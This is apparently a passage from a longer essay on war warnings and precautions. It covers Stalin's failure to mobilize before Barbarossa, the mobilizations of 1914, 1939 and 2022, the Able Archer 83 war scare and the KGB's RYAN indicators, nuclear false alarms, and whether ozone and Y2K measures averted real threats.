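Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact in August 1939. In December 1940, Hitler ordered his forces to finish preparing for Operation Barbarossa, the invasion of the Soviet Union, by 15 May 1941.

Stalin had plenty of warning of a German attack. In *What Stalin Knew*, a review of a book by the retired CIA officer David Murphy, Steury (2006) mentions a count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. On 19 May, Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo, predicted that Germany would use 150 divisions. Churchill, Roosevelt and the German ambassador in Moscow also sent warnings. Stalin wrote on a report from Prague that it was an English provocation, and told his officials to investigate. When a source in the German air force reported in mid-June that preparations were complete, Stalin called him a "disinformer".

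The count makes the evidence look clearer than it was. Steury thinks Murphy was too quick to treat everything as a sign of the invasion, including German troop movements in July 1940 and Hitler's visit to two battleships in May 1941. Stalin also had reason to distrust Churchill, because Britain would benefit greatly if the Soviet Union joined the war against Germany.

Stalin was convinced that Hitler would not attack until Germany had dealt with Britain. German deception encouraged this belief. Murphy reprints two letters in which Hitler assured Stalin that the troops in the east were there to escape British bombing and to hide preparations for invading Britain. The letters may not be authentic, though Steury finds them hard to dismiss.

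Stalin also expected Hitler to make demands before attacking. Rumours, some of which the Germans spread, said that Hitler would issue an ultimatum, perhaps for grain or control of Ukraine. Stalin could therefore see the huge army on the border as a means of bargaining and expect to have time to negotiate or mobilize once he had seen the terms, but no ultimatum came.

Meanwhile, Soviet sources predicted attacks in May and then in mid-June, and the dates passed without an invasion. Hitler had decided to invade Yugoslavia and Greece first, and at the end of April he moved Barbarossa to 22 June. Grabo writes that Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, found that earlier alerts had unfairly damaged Sorge's reputation just before his final warning.

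The Soviet Union did take some precautions. That spring it called up about 800,000 reservists under cover of training and began moving armies from the interior towards the west. But Stalin refused a general mobilization and would not let the border troops take up their battle positions. Georgy Zhukov, the chief of the general staff, recalled in his memoirs that he proposed mobilization in mid-June and Stalin replied that it would mean war. Soviet forces let German aircraft photograph areas deep inside the country and let German soldiers cross the border in search of intelligence.

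| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Evening of 21 June | After a German deserter reports an attack at dawn, Stalin approves a limited alert |
| About 1 a.m. on 22 June | The order goes out to the border districts |
| About 3.15 a.m. | German aircraft begin bombing, and the invasion starts |

The order told troops to be at full combat readiness but to avoid "provocative actions". Very few units received it before the attack began, according to World War Two Daily's *June 22, 1941* (2018). *The Period 22nd June to 5th August 1941* reports that the Soviet Union had lost 1,811 aircraft by midnight, 1,489 of them on the ground. On land, German units broke through the border defences and later surrounded hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops.

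The Soviet navy did better. Its commander, Nikolai Kuznetsov, had already raised the fleets' readiness, and he ordered a full alert shortly before midnight on 21 June. He later wrote that the fleets lost no ships in the first raids. The comparison is imperfect because the Germans were concentrating on airfields and the army, but it suggests that even a few hours of readiness could help.

### Why Stalin waited

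Historians disagree about why Stalin delayed. Murphy argues that Stalin's intelligence services served him well and that he alone was at fault. Stine (1974), in *Codeword Barbarossa*, a review of Whaley's book, notes that Whaley looked for an explanation other than inept intelligence or Stalin's stubbornness. Whaley put more weight on German deception, especially the rumours of an ultimatum, which gave Stalin a coherent but false account of the build-up.

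The Israeli historian Gabriel Gorodetsky drew on neglected Balkan archives for his book *Grand Delusion*, according to the history website HNN. He thinks Stalin was using the peace to rebuild his army and stationed troops on the border as a demonstration of force. If so, Stalin was trying something like the mixture of firmness and reassurance that Jervis later recommended. But he put the army close enough to the border for the Germans to surround it, without making it ready to fight.

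There is good evidence that Stalin feared provoking Germany. The fear appears in the text of the last order, and without it, his tolerance of the reconnaissance flights makes little sense. Unlike the leaders Jervis criticized, Stalin thought a great deal about how his precautions would look to Germany.

Stalin's fear that mobilizing would provoke an attack depended on his belief that Hitler had not decided on war. That belief was false, because Hitler had been preparing the invasion since 1940. It is also doubtful that mobilizing would have provoked Germany. Franz Halder, the chief of the German general staff, explained the need to invade by saying that the Soviets could not be expected to "do us the favor of attacking". German planners who wanted a Soviet attack were unlikely to invade out of fear of one.

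The fixed assumption about Britain therefore seems to be the deeper cause. It made an attack look unlikely and provocation look like the main way a war could start. Suppose Stalin put the chance of attack at 10 per cent and thought mobilizing would add 20 points. With the same costs as before, mobilizing would make sense to him only if he put the chance above about 17 per cent, so waiting would follow from his beliefs. If he had put it at 50 per cent, no fear of provocation could have justified waiting, as long as the troops could get ready in time.

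Stalin's officials also had reason to tell him what he wanted to hear. Ivan Proskurov, who ran military intelligence in 1939 and 1940, insisted on telling him the truth and was shot in October 1941. His successor, Filipp Golikov, suppressed or altered reports that did not fit Stalin's views, and he prospered. In March 1941, he sent Stalin a summary with accurate details of the German plans, but concluded that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation.

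False alarms explain much less. Golikov and Stalin were dismissing warnings before any of the predicted dates had passed. No earlier warning had led the Soviet Union into an expensive mobilization that it later regretted. The missed dates probably made it easier for Stalin to ignore Sorge in June, but Stalin also had other reasons to do so.

It is also unclear how much a full mobilization would have saved. The Red Army lost hundreds of thousands more men in encirclements near Kyiv in September and Vyazma in October, after months of war. But the failure to protect the aircraft is hard to defend even on Stalin's assumptions, since camouflaging them and spreading them out would not have alarmed the Germans.

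### July 1914

Stalin reportedly said that mobilization meant war, a common lesson of 1914. Boris Shaposhnikov, later the Soviet chief of staff, taught it to Soviet officers in the 1920s.

After a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Austria-Hungary threatened Serbia, which Russia supported. On 24 and 25 July, the Russian government secretly decided on measures that would speed up a later mobilization. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and Russia ordered general mobilization on 30 July. The next day, Germany demanded that Russia stop, and on 1 August it declared war on Russia. Germany soon invaded Belgium and France.

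Mobilizing was far more dangerous in 1914 than in 1941 because of the German war plan. Germany intended to defeat France before Russia's slower army was ready, so every day of Russian preparation made the plan less likely to work. Schelling adds in *Arms and Influence* that countries prepared for war by the same steps they would use to launch one, and that stopping partway was dangerous (passage reproduced in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation*, 2026). Russia also lacked a workable partial step. Its generals believed that mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary would disrupt any later mobilization against Germany.

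Historians still disagree about how much Russia's preparations mattered, as *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows. Marc Trachtenberg argues that the German generals were reacting to Russian measures, and he takes Russia's attempt to hide them as a sign that it knew they were risky. He cites Christopher Clark's judgement that the measures "greatly increased the likelihood of a general European war". L. C. F. Turner similarly thought that Germany's declaration of an emergency and its ultimatum on 31 July made it only technically the aggressor.

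The German historian Fritz Fischer held that Germany would have gone to war anyway and was pleased that Russia mobilized first, because it could then tell its own people the war was defensive. Dale Copeland, who replies to Trachtenberg, also thinks Germany wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong, and he considers the order of the mobilizations a distraction. In the formula, Trachtenberg thinks d was large and Copeland thinks it was close to zero.

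Van Evera (1984) argues that Europeans increasingly believed attackers would win quickly, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage. This mistake added to the pressure to strike early, because it made a few days' delay seem more dangerous to the generals.

According to Gavin's *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, the old idea that railway timetables forced unwilling governments into war has not held up well. But Russia's mobilization did help start the war at that time, because it gave Germany a military reason to hurry and a way to blame Russia. It is much less certain that Russia could have preserved peace by waiting, since Austria-Hungary was already at war with Serbia and German leaders expected their position to get worse each year.

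A Soviet call-up in 1941 could not have started a race to mobilize with Germany, because the German army had been mobilized for nearly two years and most of it was already on the Soviet border.

### Poland in August 1939

Poland began calling up troops secretly on 23 August 1939, using individual notices instead of posters. On the 29th it announced a general mobilization. The British and French ambassadors objected that this could ruin the remaining chance of negotiations and let Hitler blame Poland, so the government withdrew the order. It issued a new one on the 30th, with the 31st as the first day of mobilization. Germany invaded early on 1 September, while many reservists were still traveling to their units.

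The suspension did nothing to prevent the war. Hitler had already ordered an attack for 26 August and called it off only the evening before, for diplomatic reasons. Poland could not deny him an excuse, because he was prepared to make one up. He had told his generals that he would supply a pretext, whether or not anyone believed it, and on 31 August SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the border.

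The delay set Poland's mobilization back by about a day, but it did limited damage because the secret call-up had already assembled much of the army. Poland would probably have been defeated anyway, particularly after the Soviet Union invaded from the east on 17 September. Its government also had good reason to listen to the ambassadors, because it needed Britain and France to enter the war. Both did so on 3 September, though they gave Poland little direct help. Keeping the support of allies is a separate reason for delay from the fear of provoking an attack, and it can justify some delay even when an attack is certain.

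### Ukraine in 2021 and 2022

In March and April 2021, Russia gathered around 100,000 troops near Ukraine and in occupied Crimea. On 22 April its defence minister announced that the troops had completed an exercise and would return to base. No invasion followed, but much of the heavy equipment stayed behind. Outsiders still do not know whether the build-up was meant to put pressure on Ukraine and the United States, was a rehearsal, or was preparation for an attack that Russia postponed.

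Another build-up began that autumn, and the United States warned Ukraine that Russia was planning a full invasion. On 28 January 2022, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, told foreign journalists that he saw no greater threat than in the previous spring, and complained that talk of war was causing panic and hurting the economy. His statement is better evidence of a cry-wolf effect than anything Stalin is known to have said, because he explicitly compared the new warning with an earlier one that no invasion had followed.

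The Ukrainian case is still not conclusive. Ukraine had been fighting Russia and its proxies since 2014, so Ukrainians were used to the threat before the spring of 2021. Zelensky may also have been more worried than he admitted. He told *The Washington Post* in August 2022 that if he had publicly warned of an invasion the previous autumn, the country would have lost $7 billion a month. Because Ukraine had not fully mobilized in 2021, he was weighing the cost of a new precaution rather than regretting an earlier one.

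Some Ukrainian officials also feared that an open call-up would give Russia a pretext. Zelensky began calling up reservists only on 22 February, and said then that general mobilization was not yet necessary. He ordered it on the 24th, after the invasion had begun. As in 1939, the attacker had a pretext despite its target's restraint. By the time it invaded, Russia had spent weeks accusing Ukraine of planning attacks and committing genocide in the east.

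Restraint made Russia's accusations harder to believe and helped Ukraine win foreign support. It also kept the economy going during months when nobody in Kyiv could be sure that war would come. But it left the defence thin in places, especially in the south, where Russian troops advanced quickly out of Crimea.

But Ukraine's armed forces took some quieter precautions. Shortly before the first missiles struck, they moved many aircraft and mobile air-defence systems away from their usual bases, and most of the air force survived the first days. The Soviet air force had lost more than 1,400 planes on the ground in a single day because it had not moved them away from their bases.

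### When the fear is justified

The fear of provoking an attack is most reasonable when the rival is undecided, is itself afraid of being attacked, and would lose an important advantage by waiting. Germany in 1914 clearly stood to lose such an advantage, though historians dispute whether it was undecided. Hitler in 1939 and 1941 had already decided to attack and was not afraid of being attacked. No one outside Moscow knows exactly when Vladimir Putin decided to invade Ukraine, but Ukraine was not about to attack Russia, and a defensive call-up would not have made a Ukrainian attack look much more likely.

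The fear that mobilizing will provoke an attack should usually weaken as evidence of an attack accumulates. When an army has moved its field hospitals, fuel and ammunition to the border, war is more likely, but its leaders are also more likely to have already made their decision, so mobilizing is less likely to provoke them. Stalin instead became more anxious to avoid an incident as the German build-up grew.

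The risk of provoking an attack depends as much on the kind of precaution as on the rival. Moving bridges and bombers forward can look like the start of an attack, while moving aircraft away from the border or filling sandbags is hard to mistake for one. Deciding whether to mobilize in secret is harder. A hidden call-up avoids a public challenge, as Poland's did at first, but if the rival discovers it, as Germany discovered Russia's in 1914, the secrecy itself looks threatening. An open call-up may alarm a frightened rival less if the government explains it and promises to send the reservists home if the other army withdraws.

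Leaders also use the word "provocation" for several different worries. In 1973, Israel's leaders feared both escalation and the loss of American support, and a reassuring message to Egypt could address only the first. A minister who says that mobilizing would be provocative should therefore explain whether she expects it to cause an attack, give the enemy an excuse for one or offend an ally. She should also be able to name the precautions without these risks and show that she has ordered them.

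## Able Archer 83 and the reading of too much into warning signs

A government that fears provoking a rival has to guess how that rival will interpret its actions. In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. NATO officers thought the exercise was routine, but Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed some of their aircraft and put them on 30 minutes' notice.

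Over-reading means treating harmless activity as preparation for an attack. Israel made the opposite mistake in 1973, when its analysts dismissed preparations for an attack as an exercise. Over-reading usually leads only to a false alarm, but between nuclear powers it could provoke a first strike. Historians disagree about how close the Soviet Union came to launching one in 1983.

### RYAN and its list of signs

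In May 1981, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, announced RYAN, a programme to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. The name is an acronym of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Many Soviet commanders remembered the German invasion of 1941. They also worried that the Pershing II missiles, which the United States planned to station in West Germany from late 1983, could destroy Soviet command posts with almost no warning.

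RYAN gave officers abroad a list of indicators to watch. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses files of the Stasi, the East German security service, to show that the list had grown to 292 items by 1986. Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) gives examples from each part of the list, and most of these examples could easily have a harmless cause.

| Area | Sign on the KGB's list | A possible harmless cause |
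|---|---|---|
| Politics | Unusually full car parks at government buildings | A budget deadline |
| Armed forces | Troops receive protective suits | An exercise |
| Intelligence | Embassies destroy many documents | An office move |
| Civil defence | A large blood drive | A natural disaster |
| Economy | Mass slaughter of livestock | An animal disease |

Officers had to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them. If 20 officers each reported a sign they thought worthless, headquarters would receive 20 warnings without learning of their doubts. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, called the result a vicious circle. Moscow received alarming reports because it had asked for them, became alarmed and asked for more.

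In late October 1983, the KGB noticed tighter security at American bases and a burst of coded messages between Washington and London, both of which fitted its list of warning signs. But security was tighter because of the bombing of a US Marine barracks in Beirut, and the messages concerned the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

### How a checklist confirms its own hypothesis

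Yuri Andropov, who launched RYAN as head of the KGB and led the Soviet Union from November 1982, said privately in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Brian Morra, a former American intelligence officer, therefore overstated what Soviet leaders believed when he told the podcast SpyCast (2026) that RYAN began from the premise that the West would strike first, and that only the time and place were unknown. His description better fits the task of RYAN's officers, who had a long list of signs of attack and no list of signs of peace.

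Suppose each of the 292 signs has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a peaceful month. An officer who could see all of them would tick about 15 in an average peaceful month, and 20 or more in about one month in ten. So the number of ticks means little to anyone who does not know how many to expect in peacetime. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no evidence in the files that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the signs, weighted them or decided how many should raise an alarm.

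A single exercise can also produce troop flights, coded messages, protective suits and higher alert levels at once. If these four signs share a cause, they should count as one. In the earlier example, four independent signs, each three times as likely before an attack, raised its probability from 2 to 62 per cent, but one such sign would raise it only to about 6 per cent.

People who believe in a threat can also reinterpret evidence against it. KGB and Stasi agents inside NATO headquarters learned that the alliance's crisis procedures were meant to warn of a Soviet attack. The two services decided that NATO could use the same procedures to launch its own attack.

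Yet RYAN did not keep Moscow in constant alarm. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, dismissed it as regular reports that one country or another did not intend to bomb the Soviet Union in the next few days.

### What was new in the exercise

Able Archer was an annual command-post exercise, in which headquarters staff exchanged messages but no troops moved. It came at the end of Autumn Forge, a much larger series of exercises that involved real troops. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually replied with nuclear strikes.

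The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exercise quotes a British report on how it differed from earlier years. NATO had substantially changed the procedures and message formats for moving to nuclear war. Its forces also simulated moving from normal readiness through each stage of alert, whereas in earlier years they had started at the highest stage. American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, according to an official 1990 review. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington that collects declassified documents, found that features of the exercise matched warning signs on the KGB's list.

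Other changes made the exercise look less like an attack. Ronald Reagan, his vice-president and the US military chiefs stayed out of it to show it was only a rehearsal. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was in Bonn for two days of the exercise.

The Soviet response was larger than in earlier years:

- Fighter-bomber regiments in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron each, at least 108 aircraft in all if every regiment obeyed.
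- Helicopters moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.
- From 4 to 10 November, the air units involved stopped all flights except reconnaissance, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions.
- On 8 or 9 November, the KGB told its stations in Western Europe to report on an increased alert at American bases.

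### Perroots's decision

Leonard Perroots was head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. On the morning of 5 November, he read an intercept report that Soviet air divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. One squadron had trouble balancing its aircraft, which suggested to his analysts that it was loading weapons it had never carried before. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces. Perroots advised him to watch carefully, because the evidence did not yet justify a real alert.

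Perroots had seen only part of the evidence. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the later investigations reproduces a memorandum he wrote in 1989, shortly before retiring as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The memorandum cites an intelligence report of 2 December 1983, according to which the head of the Soviet Air Forces had put the whole Fourth Air Army on alert, including "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Perroots wrote that if he had known this at the time, he was not sure what he would have advised.

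Two CIA staff members who answered the memorandum said his problem was having made a correct judgement for the wrong reasons. He was right to hold back, but he did so partly because he lacked the most frightening information. An American alert could have confirmed whatever fears the Soviet commanders had and started a spiral of escalation, while watching had almost no downside.

In the same week that Soviet officers may have read too much into an exercise, American intelligence nearly missed the Soviet alert. Flying stopped just before a weekend and the Soviet holiday of 7 November, so there was an obvious harmless explanation. Analysts raised a warning only around 9 November, after photographs showed fully armed fighters at a base in East Germany.

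### How close was war?

Much of the case for a serious danger comes from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the White House on intelligence. Perroots's memorandum prompted it to investigate, and in 1990, after more than 75 interviews, it concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the report after a twelve-year effort to have it released. Jones, Blanton and Harper call it the strongest evidence that the danger was real, because no other study drew on all the American intelligence files.

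The board's best argument is that Soviet forces took many of their precautions in secret. A government that only wanted to frighten Western voters would have let people see them. Andropov was also gravely ill, and he was probably the only person who could order the use of nuclear weapons on short notice.

Perroots's memorandum, which the State Department published in 2021, strengthens the case. In it, Perroots traces the alert to the top of the Soviet Air Forces, which rules out a nervous local commander as the cause. This evidence also does not depend on Gordievsky, who, Perroots notes, knew nothing about the alert. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the State Department has since deleted the memorandum from its official history. The Archive also quotes a complaint in a confidential Soviet military journal from February 1984 that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from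 preparations for a real attack.

Miles replies that most accounts of the scare depend on Gordievsky and on American guesses about Soviet thinking. He searched archives across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and found no sign that its leaders feared an attack under cover of the exercise. In a report written before the exercise, the East German military described the scenario and stated that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. The Czechoslovak account of Able Archer is barely more than a page long. Soviet officers listened to NATO's channel for releasing nuclear weapons and believed they would recognize a real order.

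The behaviour of Soviet leaders is even harder to reconcile with a crisis. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, held an emergency meeting in September 1983 after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but its first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic business. Andropov's bodyguards recalled no emergency visits to his sickbed, and several senior officials later denied that anyone had expected an attack.

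Miles also argues that RYAN was still a research project. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the central decisions about RYAN had not been made. This is good evidence that no computer raised the alarm in November. But the KGB had already sent its London station a list of RYAN tasks that February, and the Soviet air force could order an alert without RYAN.

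Some of his other arguments are weaker. He writes that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the scenario turned to nuclear weapons, and argues that frightened commanders would not have ended it then. But the board put the end at 11 November, when the exercise finished, and if that date is right, his argument fails. The officials' memories are also less conclusive than they look because, as the National Security Archive points out, Soviet analysts knew the exercise as Autumn Forge. Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, could not remember Able Archer but named Autumn Forge among the most dangerous NATO exercises.

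Miles is probably right about the Politburo, but he makes the Soviet air force's alert sound too ordinary. He attributes it to the holiday and to a wish to remind Washington that Soviet forces were ready, but neither explains why they would secretly prepare nuclear weapons. He wrote before Perroots's memorandum was released, though he kept to his view a month after the release in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021). The available evidence shows that Soviet units were armed and nervous, and that a general on the other side had to decide whether to match them without knowing what they were doing. It does not show that Moscow was about to strike first.

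### When historians over-read

Historians who look for a war scare can read too much into ambiguous signs, as the KGB did. Jones and colleagues list Soviet measures from 1981 onwards that fit the board's theory, such as converting tractor plants to make tanks and keeping army trucks away from the harvest. Each could have another cause, and the trucks stayed away in 1984, after the exercise. In his part of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Jones calls it "eyebrow-raising" that an East German general forwarded notes of a KGB meeting on 7 November 1983, the day he gives for the start of Able Archer. Forwarding notes is routine, and Jones admits that the timing proves nothing.

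Repetition can make one source look like many. Miles traces a long series of books back to Gordievsky's recollections, which he says later writers cited through one another. Torigian's review of Miles (2021, *Article Review 1024*) begins with other famous Cold War stories that probably never happened, including Nikita Khrushchev banging his shoe at the United Nations.

Both sides of the debate are tempted to treat missing documents as evidence. Jones (2017), in *able archer 83 less frightening than many have claimed*, suggested that further secrets might show that the danger was even greater. The 2021 release partly supported him, but until then the blacked-out pages were not evidence of anything. The lack of any mention of the danger in Politburo records doesn't settle the matter either, because many Soviet files remain closed.

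### The missile alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD (the American and Canadian air defence command), the Pentagon and the headquarters of the US bomber force showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the response within minutes.

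On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. Bomber crews started their engines, but the number of missiles on the screens kept changing and differed between command posts. The satellites and radars again showed nothing. The fault returned three days later, with the same outcome.

On 26 September 1983, six weeks before Able Archer, a year-old Soviet satellite system reported missiles on their way from the United States. The system could give at most 25 minutes' warning. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and the General Staff accepted his decision. Petrov later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to use far more. He checked the alarm against his idea of an attack rather than against a second sensor, which is riskier because an enemy might have a different plan.

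Miles takes the General Staff's quick agreement as a sign that it did not expect an attack, but the General Staff may equally have agreed because it distrusted a new system. A senior Soviet official later noted that American computers had mistaken geese for missiles, and thought Moscow should be just as sceptical of its own computers.

### Checks that reduce both errors

The simplest way to avoid over-reading warning signs is to demand more evidence before acting, but this also leads to more missed threats. Adding a second, independent source can work better. Suppose two sensors each detect 90 per cent of attacks and each give a false alarm in 10 per cent of quiet periods, and their mistakes are unrelated.

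| Rule for raising the alarm | Attacks detected | Quiet periods with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 90% | 10% |
| Both of two sensors | 81% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 99% | 19% |
| At least two of three sensors | 97.2% | 2.8% |

Only the last rule improves on a single sensor in both columns, and it does so only if the sensors are independent. In 1979, several command posts saw the same false attack because they shared the same bad data, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real.

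Another check is to look for signs that an attack needs and an exercise lacks. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that a KGB general, Lev Shapkin, wanted to limit the list to signs that were indispensable for a surprise attack, and warned against being deceived by the large number of others. The shorter list would have left out the blood drives and the car parks. But such a list leads to missed attacks if a sign on it turns out not to be indispensable, as Israel found when Egypt attacked without the bombers it was supposed to need. Signs that an attack physically requires, such as an order to release the weapons, are safer.

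It can also help to name the decisive evidence in advance, as Israel's analysts should have done in 1973. In May 1984, American analysts concluded that Moscow had not feared an attack, because it had readied only selected air units. The board objected that they had never specified what the Soviet Union would have done if it had been afraid. It wanted estimates on questions this serious to set out alternative scenarios and compare the risks of being wrong about each. Even an estimated 10 per cent chance that Soviet fear was real would have justified some minor precautions.

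NATO could have taken two such precautions without becoming slower to notice a real attack. Perroots suggested moving the exercise away from the 7 November holiday, so that a halt in Soviet flying would be easier to interpret. By spring 1984, according to the National Security Archive, some American officials also thought it wise to tell the Soviet Union about nuclear exercises beforehand.

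## Averted threats that look like false alarms

The Soviet Union did not attack during Able Archer 83, and Egypt and Syria did not attack Israel in May 1973. A warning can pass without an attack for several reasons, each with a different lesson for the next warning.

### Four histories of a quiet month

Suppose that Arland's analyst warns of an attack, the minister calls up the reserves, and no attack comes.

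| History | What happened in Borland | Without the call-up | Lesson for Arland |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | The pontoons were for the floods | No attack | Find out why the analyst was wrong |
| Postponed | Its leaders put off the attack for their own reasons | No attack yet | Expect it later |
| Averted | Its leaders saw the reserves and gave up | An attack | Do the same again |
| Luck | Its army set out, but the river swept away the bridges | The same failed attack | Prepare better |

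Historians have read Israel's quiet spring of 1973 as an absence of threat, a postponement and an averted attack.

Even without knowing the history, the minister can estimate the chance that the call-up averted an attack. In the earlier example, the chance of attack after an alarm was 15.5 per cent. If a call-up deters four attacks in five, and we ignore postponement and luck, then after a quiet month there is a 13 per cent chance that the call-up averted an attack and an 87 per cent chance that none was coming. The minister would probably be wrong to announce that she saved the country, though a critic could not be sure that she wasted the money. She may still have been right to mobilize, given the odds at the time.

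### Two prevention paradoxes

Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) observes that people blame the captain of the *Titanic* for hitting the iceberg, but would have given him little credit for avoiding it. Successful precautions tend to look needless because the harm did not occur, a problem now often called the "prevention paradox."

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the term differently in 1981, to mean that a measure can help a population greatly while offering little to each person in it. One of his examples was diphtheria immunization in Britain, where doctors had to immunize roughly 600 children to save one life. John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* explains Rose's view that reducing small risks for many people often does more good than reducing large risks for a few.

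Rose's paradox can arise even when everybody agrees that the danger is real and the measure works. A parent can accept both and still be right that the injection will probably make no difference to her own child. In the newer sense of the paradox, people disagree about whether there was any danger, so evidence about what would have happened without the precaution can change their minds.

### Ozone

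The worst predictions made in the 1980s about ozone loss and skin cancer did not come true, largely because governments acted on them. A critic mentioned on Marginal Revolution still cited those warnings as an example of exaggeration.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. British scientists reported in 1985 that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit CFCs and later phased them out. Chlorine in the upper atmosphere peaked around 2000 and then slowly declined.

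In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world where CFC production had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. That world lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065. The figure depends on the assumed growth, but observations also support the case for an averted threat. Scientists had measured the chemical reactions and the early damage, and a hole still opens over Antarctica every spring.

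### Czechoslovakia in May 1938

On 19 May 1938, reports reached Prague that German troops were gathering near the border. Czechoslovakia called up nearly 200,000 men the next day, and Britain and France warned Germany against attacking. When no attack came, many Western newspapers concluded that firmness had made Hitler back down.

British military attachés drove through the border areas at the time and found no unusual troop concentrations. Stronger evidence came from a draft invasion plan dated 20 May, which was among the German documents captured at the end of the war. It stated that Hitler did not intend to attack Czechoslovakia in the immediate future without provocation. The call-up therefore probably did not avert an attack.

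The crisis may have made matters worse. Hitler was furious at appearing to have retreated, and on 30 May he signed a new version of the plan, in which he declared his "unalterable decision" to smash Czechoslovakia. His forces were to be ready by 1 October. Historians disagree about whether the crisis changed his intentions or only his timetable.

The episode also affected the next warning. When the British government considered warning Hitler again that September, its ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, argued strongly against repeating what it had done in May. He feared that another public warning would provoke Hitler. His objection wasn't a cry-wolf effect, because he took the danger of war seriously.

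An adversary's records can show that a warning credited with preventing an attack was a false alarm, but they usually become available too late to help. If Germany had not been defeated and its records captured, people might still cite the crisis of May 1938 as proof that Czechoslovakia's mobilization deterred Hitler.

### The Year 2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending on this problem, known as Y2K, range from $300 billion to $500 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Yet only minor problems occurred on 1 January 2000. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, told USINFO (2000), a US government information service, that the calm showed the work had succeeded. Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist who had been sceptical beforehand, argued in *The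 Y2K scare* that most of the money was wasted.

The lack of major Y2K disruption in the United States doesn't show whether repairs averted a disaster or the threat was exaggerated, because both explanations predict it. In November 1999, the U.S. Department of Commerce forecast no lasting effect on national output. Places that did little to prepare provide more useful evidence.

Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999. A special committee of the US Senate expressed "far less confidence" in other countries' readiness than in America's that month, in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Some members of Congress had named China, Russia and Italy as likely to suffer most, according to Nextgov (1999). None of the three suffered serious disruption, which the committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), called "somewhat surprising".

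Suppose people who feared Y2K had given an 80 per cent chance of serious disruption in at least one of those three countries, and sceptics had given 5 per cent. Calm in all three would then multiply the odds that the sceptics were right by 4.75 (95 divided by 20). If those who feared Y2K had given a 90 per cent chance of calm in the United States, and sceptics 99 per cent, calm there would multiply the odds by only 1.1 (99 divided by 90).

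Defenders of the spending reply that the comparison is unfair. CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong. This may be true of Venezuela, but it's a weak explanation for Italy.

Italy also did more than its reputation suggests. Thomas (2017), who led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte for several years, cites estimates in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that in 1999 the United States spent $195 on Y2K per telephone line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. But these figures cover only one year, and the United States had started much earlier. Its total of $100 billion comes to about $580 per line. If Italy spent nearly all its Y2K money in 1999, it got a similar result for about a sixth of the cost per line.

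Latecomers could also use tools that others had paid to develop. Thomas reports that the cost of repairs fell from one or two dollars per line of code to a few pennies. Quiggin asks why, in that case, Australia did not wait and copy Italy. Waiting would have been cheaper for Australia, but somebody had to develop the tools first.

American small businesses make a better comparison, because they used similar equipment in the same country. Many had done nothing, and most of those seem to have had no trouble or to have fixed faults as they appeared.

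Tests and failures give more direct evidence of the threat. When a Swedish nuclear plant tested its computers by setting them forward to January 2000, the computers shut down the reactor. Britain found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. An uncorrected program used in nine British hospitals miscalculated women's ages, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

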